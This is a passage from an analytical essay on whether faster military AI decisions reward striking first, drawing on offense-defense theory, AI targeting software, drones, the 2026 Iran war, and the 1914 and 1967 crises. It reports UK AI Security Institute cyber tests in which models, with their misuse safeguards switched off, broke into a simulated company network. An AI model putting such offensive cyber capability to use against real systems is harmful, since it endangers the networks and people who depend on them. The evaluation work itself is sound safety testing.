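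A person would still have to decide, but under terrible conditions. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, points out that this bunker officer would rank far below a senior commander. Petrov could call the radar stations to check his warning, but the bunker officer might have nobody to call if the system had just reported that Moscow was silent.

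Belyakov's proposal would have relied on deterrence, since it included telling the adversary when the automatic system was switched on, but the leadership didn't support it. Their decision fits Horowitz's argument, because a state that expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack has little need for a machine that decides by itself. It fits the skeptics' explanation equally well, since leaders who want control would also refuse. A country that refused to automate even though it doubted it could retaliate would be better evidence for the skeptics.

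### Conventional and cyber forces

Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a few surviving weapons can be enough to deter an attack. Soviet planners could accept losing 85 percent of their mobile launchers, but an air force that lost 85 percent of its aircraft on the first morning would probably lose the air war. Conventional forces therefore have no equivalent of a second-strike capability. Dispersing aircraft and keeping reserves can reduce the damage from a surprise attack, but can't guarantee that enough will survive.

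If insecurity is what tempts states to automate, they should be much quicker to automate conventional forces than nuclear ones, as Horowitz and colleagues expected in 2019. Confidence in nuclear retaliation doesn't seem to remove the temptation to automate, since the United States is confident it could retaliate and still wants conventional forces that can fight at machine speed.

A secure nuclear arsenal may still limit the consequences of a fast conventional defeat. Horowitz notes that nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war, and that even a rapid defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine their deterrent. A country without nuclear weapons has no such deterrent, so it has more reason to fear waiting.

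The victim of a cyberattack can often still strike back, because shutting down a power grid doesn't destroy the victim's hacking tools. But the victim can't be sure that its tools will work, since the rival may have fixed the security flaws they rely on. That gives states a reason to use such tools early, even when a first strike couldn't disarm the rival.

Fast conventional and cyber weapons can also weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Barrett describes a scenario in which NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts to win a conventional battle, and Russian leaders conclude that NATO is trying to disable their nuclear weapons. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that Russian doctrine allowed for a nuclear first strike after an attack on key parts of the country's warning or command systems. Horowitz and colleagues worried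 that autonomous software could accidentally enter such a network during a conflict.

The effect could also be the opposite. Because military AI spreads easily, weaker countries might use it to catch up in conventional forces. They would then have less need to threaten nuclear war.

### If surveillance makes weapons easier to find

Horowitz starts from how confident states are in their forces, leaving AI aside, but AI could change that confidence. He accepts that some kinds of AI surveillance would probably weaken second-strike capabilities if they worked as well as strategists imagine, and that faster technical progress makes this more likely.

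A disarming strike still faces large practical obstacles. Finding and attacking even one submarine can take hours or days. States with several kinds of nuclear forces have further protection. For example, Chinese submarines have to pass through chokepoints to threaten the whole United States, but China's land-based mobile missiles can already reach it. A country that relies on one small, exposed force lacks this protection.

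Better American surveillance would therefore first frighten the least secure countries, which Horowitz argues are also the most tempted to automate. A crisis between two nuclear states would be dangerous if either doubted its ability to retaliate, even if the other felt calm.

A government could also quickly lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. A submarine crew may not know that an enemy is following it, so the government could feel secure for years and then panic over a report of a breakthrough in tracking. It might then adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, even if the report was wrong.

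A frightened government could build more missiles instead of automating its launch decisions. Horowitz suggests in a note that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launchers might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. But more missiles would also give a rival more to fear from a first strike. The Insider reports that since February 2026, Russia and the United States have had no agreement limiting their arsenals, for the first time since the 1970s.

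## Whether faster decisions favour the attacker or the defender

Rivals that arm to protect themselves can end up less safe. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this security dilemma can be severe or almost disappear, depending on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether weapons for attacking look different from weapons for defending. His argument is now the core of *offense-defense theory*.

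### Jervis's two variables

According to Jervis, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first is how much a state has to spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, both sides can feel safe with roughly equal forces, and an arms race will tend to slow down. The second question, which matters most in a crisis, is whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to absorb the other side's blow.

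Geography and technology largely determine both. Mountains, rivers and long distances help defenders because an attacker has to cross them under fire. States have a reason to use weapons early if an enemy could easily destroy them before use. Jervis added that it matters where a weapon is vulnerable. A bomber that is easy to destroy on the runway creates a reason to strike first, but one that is easy to shoot down in flight does not.

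The other variable is whether a state can protect itself by means that are of little use for attack. A fortress can't advance into enemy territory. Russia built its railroads to a wider gauge than its neighbors did, which made an invasion in either direction harder to supply. Where defensive means differ from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognize one another by what they buy, and an aggressor that starts buying offensive weapons gives the others time to prepare.

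Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds and gave a nuclear example of each.

| Who has the advantage | Can rivals tell attack from defense? | What Jervis expected | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No | Arms races, and crises that become wars because even peaceful states gain by attacking | Both sides rely on land-based missiles with several warheads each |
| Defender | No | A security dilemma that careful states can manage | Both rely on single-warhead missiles that are hard to destroy in their silos |
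| Attacker | Yes | Aggression is possible, but others get warning of it | Both rely on submarines that the other can find |
| Defender | Yes | Very little danger | Both rely on submarines that the other can't find |

He thought that most of history resembled the second row and that Europe before 1914 came close to the first.

The missiles in the first row show how a technology can reward striking first without making anything faster. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while its rival still has 50. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles by firing 20, and it keeps 80.

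### A balance that is hard to measure

In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to make the theory more precise by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 billion to overcome a defense that cost $1 billion, the ratio is 3 and the defender has a large advantage. The calculation assumes that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so that a badly led army doesn't make a technology look weak.

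Critics doubt that anyone can do this calculation reliably, since most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". German tanks led the invasion of France in 1940, but a well-placed reserve of French tanks could have cut the invaders off. Egypt's antiaircraft missiles could only shoot at aircraft that came to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their protection.

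*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examines railroads, improved artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. Lieber concludes that technology occasionally favors one side, but that perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If he is right, even clear evidence that AI helps attackers would be of little use in predicting whether states will fight. But his conclusion is about attack and defense in general, and a narrower advantage from moving first could still matter in a crisis.

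Blagden (2021) points out in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that the idea still influences policy debates, including those about crises in East Asia and about whether using cyber weapons first gives an advantage.

A common rule of thumb in this literature is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Decision speed doesn't fit either category, because a headquarters that decides faster can use that speed to move an armored column or to direct artillery at one.

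### When the advantage is in the software

An army needs the functions of AI targeting software as much to repel an invasion as to launch one. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven, the US military's main AI targeting platform, built largely by the company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sources on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the system ranks the weapons available to hit each one. A user can then order the strike and watch the result. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* adds that such tools help to estimate damage and compare possible plans.

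Jervis identified defensive weapons by physical signs, such as short range and immobility. Software has no range, and satellites cannot photograph an update that turns a defensive planning tool into an offensive one. The change can also happen overnight, whereas building bombers or landing ships would give rivals years of warning. The headquarters also becomes harder to notice because it needs fewer people. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

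Decision software therefore pushes states toward the two rows of Jervis's table in which rivals can't tell attack from defense. The effect is only partial because rivals can still see the weapons. An interceptor with a range of 20 kilometers can't hit a distant capital, however fast its software is. The problem is worst when the software directs long-range missiles and aircraft, which can already both attack and defend, and in cyber operations, where there is hardly any hardware to see.

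*Offensive realists*, as Blagden describes them, think this loss matters little. In their view, states can't safely judge each other's intentions from their weapons anyway, since aggressors have reason to disguise their aims.

### Attacking well and moving first

An advantage in attacking helps whichever side is attacking at a given point in a war, while an advantage in moving first helps only the side that starts the war. A technology can provide either advantage without the other. In Fearon's formula, the advantage in moving first is the gap between striking first and striking second.

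Tanks that can break through trenches help attackers. But a country invaded in spring can use its own tanks to counterattack in summer, so it may lose little by not striking first, as long as its tanks survive the first days.

Strong defenses can even reward the first mover. Jervis noted that an army that can build defenses quickly may be able to keep territory it has just seized. If two countries claim an undefended island, and storming a defended beach works only one time in five, whichever country lands first has an 80 percent chance of keeping the island. Each country has a strong incentive to land first because the defender has such a large advantage.

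Work on uncrewed weapons often examines what makes attacking attractive but not its timing. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons may make war more likely: better odds of success, lower economic costs and greater political benefits from fighting. Each could tempt a state to attack, but none gives it a reason to attack now rather than later. The dissertation also recommends that the United States lower the cost of mobilizing its forces, because this would make its promise to defend others more believable to rivals. In that case, being quicker helps the side that wants to prevent the war.

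Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects wars to become more frequent but less decisive as machines replace soldiers and fighting costs fewer lives. Governments often learn from a war how much the other side is willing to suffer, and a battle between machines reveals less about that. If wars decide less, a government also gains less by starting one, so automation could make war more frequent while weakening the reason to rush into it.

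The balance can also differ between domains within one war. Jervis observed that in 1914, Europe's armies were under pressure to move first, but its navies weren't, because mines, submarines and coastal forts protected fleets in their harbors.

### Air and missile defense

Faster decisions help a defender that is short of time. Suppose ten missiles are approaching a base and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping one. A crew with time for a single shot at each missile will let two through on average and has an 11 percent chance of stopping them all. A crew that decides quickly enough to see which missiles it missed and fire again at those will let through 0.4 on average and has a 66 percent chance of stopping them all. It will use about 12 interceptors, while a slower crew would have to fire two at every missile from the start, 20 in all, for the same protection.

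An attacker gains less from a surprise salvo against a fast defense, which makes a crisis calmer. This effect ends when the defender runs out of interceptors. If 40 missiles arrive and the base has 24 interceptors, at least 16 missiles get through, however good the software is.

Cost has usually favored the attacker in missile defense. A reference article on doc.surf describes the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of adding a missile with the price of stopping it. During the Cold War, the United States would have needed dozens of short-range Sprint interceptors for every warhead the Soviet Union added. Putting several warheads on each missile made the ratio so bad for the defender that it settled the debate over missile defense, and concern about the ratio helped persuade both countries to sign the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. Faster software saves some interceptors,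 but far too few to reverse such a ratio.

Attackers can automate as well. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, writes that militaries are developing drone swarms to overwhelm air defenses and clear the way for crewed aircraft. Some loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, already seek out radars. The same advances also improve defenses, and the threat from swarms is already driving this work. A defender may still be at a disadvantage if it has to use expensive missiles against cheap drones.

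Defenses can also make a first strike more attractive when they protect the side that launches it. If two states each have 100 missiles and defenses that can stop 20, and one state fires everything, 80 missiles get through. If those destroy 80 of the victim's missiles before they can launch, the victim has only 20 left to fire back. The attacker's defenses can stop all of them, though the same defenses stopped only a fifth of the first strike. This is why Jervis classed the defense of cities as offensive between nuclear powers. Faster missile defense on a ship reduces a rival's incentive to attack, but a faster national shield may give its owner a reason to attack.

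### Drones and ground combat

An attacking army has to move in the open, so anything that spots and hits moving targets tends to help the defender. In Ukraine, small drones have done this on a far larger scale than in any earlier war. By 2025, vehicles and groups of soldiers were in constant danger 10 kilometers or more from the front line. Russia kept advancing, but slowly and with very heavy losses.

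Both sides in Ukraine shortened the time between seeing a target and hitting it, but neither could restore the rapid armored advances of earlier wars. In August 2026, the Russian outlet BFM.ru described Ukraine as one of the testing grounds for Maven, the American targeting software, in *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven*. Even with good software, it is hard to break through a front where both sides can see almost everything that moves.

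Ukraine also provided the war's clearest example of a successful surprise attack. In June 2025, its security service hit bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. It succeeded because it was kept secret and the aircraft were parked in the open, the kind of vulnerability Jervis warned about. It owed little to quick decisions. The two countries had already been at war for more than three years, but a state could start a war in the same way.

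The number of drones may matter more than their speed. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their simple model of a ground invasion, extra investment helps the attacker when forces are small and the defender when they are large. For example, if each drone team can watch 5 kilometers of a 100-kilometer front, ten teams leave half of it open, and an invader needs only one gap, but twenty teams can cover the whole front.

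This pattern gives an attacker a reason to move before the defender has deployed. Drones in a warehouse don't protect the front, so a state that expects to be safe after a week of mobilization is exposed during that week. Faster orders, and software that can send thousands of drones to the right places, would shorten the exposure. Here speed favors the defender, provided it starts mobilizing at the first warning. Its rival might then mistake the mobilization for preparations to attack.

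The sea crossing also protects Taiwan. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply four indicators based on Glaser and Kaufmann's work, including cost and territorial goals. They argue that drones can strengthen Taiwan's position by increasing an invader's losses, disrupting its supplies and making it less sure of the outcome. But Taiwan would have to buy drones cheaply, keep producing them under pressure and change how its forces fight. The same drones could also help Chinese forces hold a small outlying island after taking it, as in the example of the two claimants.

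Armies have a reason to remove human control from ground drones that has little to do with reaction time. A remote operator needs a radio link, and the enemy can jam it. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players fought two tabletop battles between small American and Russian forces, under rules that included jamming. Opponents could exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of crewed or fully autonomous ones, and players often used the remotely operated vehicles as bait. Two games can't show how a real battle would go, but they suggest that an army may automate firing just to keep its machines working. Defenders need this as much as attackers do.

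### Strikes on command systems and nuclear forces

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is the best evidence so far of what fast targeting adds to a first strike. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. RUSI notes that the United States had not carried out precision strikes this fast in its modern history.

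O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed on the first day. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that more than 150 people also died that day at a school in Minab, which American forces probably hit because of outdated data.

A high rate of strikes matters because many targets move. In a hypothetical attack on a country with 200 mobile missile launchers, the attacker hits some of them each hour, and then a tenth of those left fire or drive off to hiding places.

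| Strikes per hour | Launchers that escape or fire each hour | Launchers destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 percent of those left | 71 |
| 40 | 10 percent of those left | 167 |
| 40 | 50 percent of those left | 100 |

In this invented example, an attacker that acts ten times faster destroys more than four-fifths of the launchers instead of about a third. In the last row, the victim also gets faster, so that half of its remaining launchers escape each hour, and the attacker destroys only half of the force.

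The Iran war was much closer to the middle row. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, combined with Anthropic's model Claude, had sped up the campaign and reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike. This is the effect critics of machine speed worry about. But the United States and Israel had far stronger air forces, and would probably have done great damage even with slower software.

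The pace fell after the first day. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which works out at about 320 a day after the first. Attackers choose when a war starts, so they can prepare a long list of fixed targets beforehand and hit them all at once. Part of the first day's total therefore reflects preparation that a patient attacker could do without fast software. Software makes a bigger difference in the following hours, when the attacker has to find the targets it missed before they move.

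Human approval didn't prevent this pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Many officers can review different targets at the same time, and they can approve fixed targets days ahead. RUSI cautions that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Still, the campaign fits the skeptics' point that an attacker is under less time pressure than the side that has to respond, so requiring human approval puts it at little disadvantage.

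The opening blow also didn't win the war. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months later, Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. In July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A government could conclude from Iran that striking first works extremely well if it counts destroyed targets, or the opposite if it looks at the political result.

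Even the higher tempo would not be enough against nuclear forces, because the 33 launchers that escape in the middle row could still retaliate.

AI targeting weakens one safeguard that Jervis valued. He pointed out that submarine-launched missiles aren't much use against other submarines. A state could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening its rival's submarines, and it could reassure its rival by giving up hunting them. He acknowledged that navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping, which makes this harder to give up. The problem is worse for software that finds mobile missiles. The United States can't give it up without also losing its ability to find conventional launchers like Iran's, and a nuclear rival can't confirm that the software ignores the rival's missiles.

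### Cyber operations

AI has improved faster at attacking computer networks than at most military tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. The institute's estimate the previous November was eight months.

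On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. It had tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. Earlier in the year, according to AISI, the first model to complete an easier simulated attack succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

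These results show what a fast attacker can do on a network with no active defenders. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI noted that the simulated networks in its earlier tests had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real defender could cut off part of a network after an alarm. If an attack takes five hours and sets off an alarm in the first hour, a team that needs eight hours to respond is too late, but software that responds in a minute may stop it.

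Results from tests on real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Better tools also help defenders, who can use them to search their own software for flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks, as in their model of invasions, investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

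| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent |

As both sides improve, the attacker's chance rises and then collapses, because hardly any flaws are left that only the attacker knows about. But the last row assumes that the defender has fixed every flaw it found by the time of the attack. If it has fixed only 80 percent of them, the attacker's chance goes back up to 90 percent.

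How fast a defender can repair its systems may therefore matter more than how fast it can find the flaws. Organizations often delay repairs because someone must test and approve them. Letting software install repairs without waiting for approval would remove a human check without threatening any other country, although a bad repair could shut down the defender's systems.

Until repairs catch up, states will still have a reason to use their hacking tools early, and a lead in AI may not last long. AISI found that models anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. But it warned that this didn't predict how quickly those models would match the latest jump in capabilities.

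None of this proves that a cyber first strike would achieve much. The Cato Institute published an essay soon after Jervis's death in December 2021 arguing that there was no evidence that offense is the best course in cybersecurity. AI has since made breaking in much easier, but an attacker still needs detailed knowledge of particular machines to damage them physically, and victims can usually restore their systems. A cyberattack would be most dangerous in the opening minutes of a conventional war, when a victim unable to detect incoming attacks for even a few hours could lose its air force.

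### The four domains compared

The entries in the table are judgments based on the evidence above, and they apply to two rivals with similar software. If only one side has such software, that side gains in every row.

| Domain | Who gains more from faster decisions | Does speed make it pay to strike first? | Can a rival tell attack from defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and missile defense | The side that is struck, until it runs out of interceptors | Less than before for ships and bases, but possibly more if a national shield could stop a weakened retaliation | Partly, from the range and location of the interceptors |
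| Drones and ground combat | Usually the defender, if its drones are already deployed | Only before the defender has mobilized, or where land is thinly held | Poorly, since the same drones do both |
| Command systems and nuclear forces | The attacker, unless the victim can scatter its forces in time | Yes against exposed conventional forces, but very little against secure nuclear ones | Hardly at all, since the same software finds both kinds of target |
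| Cyber operations | The attacker for now, and perhaps the defender once repairs are fast | Yes while flaws remain open, though the damage is usually temporary | No |

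## Whether belief in a first-strike advantage has started wars

Leaders in a crisis act on what they believe about striking first, and they can be badly wrong. The standard example is the First World War. In the summer of 1914, many European leaders thought a lead of a day or two could decide a war, although the weapons of the time strongly favored the defender.

### The July crisis of 1914

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. With German backing, Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, and France was allied with Russia.

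The armies of the time relied on reservists who lived at home in peacetime. To go to war, a country had to *mobilize*, calling up the reservists and carrying them to the border by train on schedules that its general staff had prepared years in advance. This could multiply an army's strength in two weeks. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, so it planned to attack through Belgium and defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready. Each day that Russia prepared without a German response made this plan less likely to work.

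| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 24–25 | Russia's government decides to stand by Serbia and to begin secret preparations for mobilization. |
| July 28 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| July 29 | Russia orders mobilization against Austria-Hungary only. |
| July 30, about 3 a.m. | The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urges Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated settlement. |
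| July 30, 6 p.m. | Russia orders full mobilization. |
| July 31 | Germany confirms the Russian order shortly before noon and starts its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. |
| August 1 | Germany and France mobilize. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| August 3–4 | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium. |

The timetables made it hard for Russia to mobilize only part of its army. In an exchange that opens *Russian Mobilization*, a Russian official explained that calling up only the 13 army corps meant for Austria-Hungary would disrupt the call-up of the rest, leaving Russia unable to defend its border with Germany if Germany joined the war.

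### A mistaken faith in attack

*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that a false belief in the power of attack was a principal cause of the war. Machine guns, repeating rifles, barbed wire and railroads had made defenders much stronger, as recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria had shown. Yet every European power adopted an offensive plan between 1892 and 1913.

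The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove mathematically that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch did not account for defenders shooting from behind cover at men crossing open ground.

The political scientist Jack Snyder, in the same issue of *International Security*, traced the mistake to the armies' own interests. An offensive lets officers fight according to their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's. It also helps them justify larger forces and more independence from civilian leaders.

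The belief that attackers had the advantage made small delays look dangerous. A two-day lead in calling up soldiers matters a great deal if a slightly larger army can overrun a province, but little if defenders can hold against a larger force. General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day's delay. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, told Austria-Hungary that every hour made the situation worse. The Prussian war minister was calmer and thought Germany could start two or three days late and still finish first.

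Many leaders also thought a country could keep its mobilization secret for a short time. Austria-Hungary had mobilized near the Russian border during a crisis in 1912, and Russian intelligence had missed it. Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, hoped to keep Russia's mobilization secret in 1914. He apparently didn't know that the army would announce it on public posters, and the German ambassador brought one to his ministry the next morning.

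Van Evera compared these beliefs with what happened and found that rivals noticed most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within one or two days. The largest lead anyone could gain was therefore about two to four days. Leaders had estimated this lead roughly correctly but overestimated how much it would help them. Russia, for example, invaded Germany before fully mobilizing and lost an army at Tannenberg within weeks.

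One part of the German plan did depend on moving first. The advance through Belgium needed the railway tunnels and bridges at the fortress of Liège, and German troops could capture them intact only if they surprised the Belgians. Germany therefore had to attack almost as soon as it mobilized, while other countries could mobilize and then wait at the border.

The people involved left little direct testimony about their motives, and Van Evera concluded only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive". Generals who wanted a hesitant government to mobilize also had good reason to exaggerate the danger of delay, so their warnings may not show what they believed.

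### How much the fear of moving second explains

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that railway timetables overrode politics in 1914. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he points out that Russian ministers deliberately risked provoking Germany with their early preparations. If they hadn't known the risk, they would have had no reason to hide the preparations.

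Those preparations also helped start serious negotiations. Bethmann had assumed Russia was bluffing and pressed Austria-Hungary to compromise only after he learned of the partial mobilization. On Trachtenberg's account, military measures gave governments a reason to seek a deal but left them no time to reach one.

He also cites research showing that Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war with France would be a "long and tedious struggle". Moltke, Germany's top soldier, therefore didn't share the faith in quick victory that Van Evera describes. But a general who expects a long war can still believe that the first days will matter, so this evidence counts more against a cult of the offensive than against a fear of delay.

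Fearon also objects that leaders became concerned about striking first only late in the crisis, and that to the end they weighed it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. On July 30, the French government ordered its troops to stay 10 kilometers back from the border, which by Joffre's reckoning was equivalent to more than half a day's delay. French ministers wanted Britain and their own public to see Germany as the attacker, and German leaders wanted their own people to see the war as defensive.

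Fearon still argues that the perceived first-strike advantage played a role. It left fewer settlements that both sides would respect, so a few threatening moves were enough to commit them to war.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, rejects the preemptive explanation for Germany altogether, arguing that German leaders neither lost control of events nor attacked because they feared their enemies would move first. In a reply to Trachtenberg, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war in 1914 to facing a stronger Russia later. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years. If Copeland is right, the war was mainly preventive, and the exact order of the mobilizations matters little.

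Fear of moving second therefore explains the Russian and French mobilizations better than it explains Germany's decision to fight. A false belief in the value of a head start shortened the crisis and made it harder to settle. The same belief might not have caused a war among governments less willing to risk one.

### Counting preemptive wars

The political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 to find out how often such fears lead to war. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, he counted a war as preemptive if it broke out primarily because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon. He excluded wars of conquest and preventive wars.

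Only three wars met this standard:

- The First World War.
- China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, as American-led forces advanced toward its border.
- Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967.

Reiter found motives besides preemption in all three wars. If Lieber and Copeland are right about Germany, the First World War may not count as preemptive.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reached much higher figures with a broader definition. Among 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, he classed between 19 and 33 percent as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. He used databases that record which states wanted to change the existing order. When a state content with that order attacked one that wanted to change it, Lindley inferred that the attacker had acted out of fear.

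The databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so Lindley couldn't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. His rule can also miss a government with both motives, such as one that wants more territory and fears an attack. Together, the two counts suggest that most governments that went to war out of fear were worried about the coming years rather than the coming days.

Lindley also found that the states that attacked out of fear had, on average, less than half the power of their targets, while those that attacked to change the existing order had at least twice their targets' power. If this pattern holds in an automation race, the side with the slower and weaker forces might be more likely to strike first out of fear.

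### The Six-Day War

In May 1967, the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops near Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved a large army into the Sinai desert, demanded that United Nations peacekeepers leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan then signed a defense pact with Egypt. Israel called up its reserves, who made up most of its army, but its economy couldn't spare them for long.

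On the morning of June 5, nearly the whole Israeli air force flew low toward Egypt's airfields. It arrived after the dawn patrols had landed and while many senior officers were on their way to work. In about three hours, it destroyed roughly 300 aircraft, most of them parked in the open. Without air cover, the Egyptian army lost Sinai within days.

This first-strike advantage was real and very large, unlike the lead generals hoped for in 1914. Either air force could have done terrible damage to the other by catching it on the ground. Israel nevertheless waited about three weeks, partly because the United States had warned it against firing the first shot. Egypt had prepared its own attack for late May, but Nasser canceled it after the United States and the Soviet Union urged restraint. On June 2, he told his commanders to expect an Israeli strike within days and chose to absorb it, because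 he thought attacking first would do Egypt too much political harm.

Some of those involved later questioned whether Israel had faced an imminent attack. Menachem Begin, who had been a minister in 1967, said in 1982 that Egypt's troops in Sinai didn't prove that Nasser was about to attack. American intelligence had expected Israel to win no matter who struck first. Surprise may have affected how many people and aircraft Israel lost more than it affected which side won.

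### The crises that leaders avoid

First-strike incentives could be strong even though there have been only three preemptive wars in more than a century and a half. Leaders who see that a crisis could quickly become a war have reason to stay out of it, and a count of wars leaves out the crises they avoided.

In an invented example, two groups of rivals each have 100 disputes. Leaders in the first group have little to gain from striking first, so they let 60 disputes grow into crises, of which 5 percent end in war. Leaders in the second group have a great deal to gain from striking first, and this frightens them into settling 90 disputes early, but 30 percent of the other ten become wars. Each group fights three wars, so a historian who counted only wars would miss that a crisis in the second group is six times as likely to end in war.

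Even a mistaken belief about how wars start can make leaders careful. Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* described how military schedules dragged European leaders into war, and President John F. Kennedy had it in mind during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but very valuable in that crisis.

Political concerns can also keep a leader from striking first, even one who is almost certain that an attack is coming. On October 6, 1973, Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. The army's chief of staff asked to strike first from the air, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because Israel would need American help and couldn't risk being seen as starting the war. By Reiter's definition, the war that followed wasn't preemptive, although Israel had both a motive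 to strike first and enough warning to do it.

A moral objection to starting wars may have a similar effect. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's collection of released records, gives this objection as probably the main reason the United States didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* also points out that a first-strike advantage can contribute to a war that isn't classed as preemptive, so counting only preemptive wars misses some of the effect. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) found only mixed support for the broader claim that offensive advantages cause war.

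Reiter's count is therefore good evidence that leaders seldom choose to preempt. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if they had minutes to decide instead of the days or weeks they had in 1914, 1962 and 1967. Concern about political consequences restrained leaders who had time to think about them and to hear from allies.

### From railway timetables to software

Van Evera argues that how much a state gains by moving first depends on how secretly it can mobilize or attack, how far the move would change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let the state conquer or defend. If any of the three is missing, there is no advantage. The table compares the two historical cases with a hypothetical government that secretly lets its weapons fire without human approval.

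| | July 1914 | June 1967 | Secret switch to automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long could the first move stay secret? | Usually 6 to 18 hours | Until the aircraft neared their targets | Possibly until the first shot |
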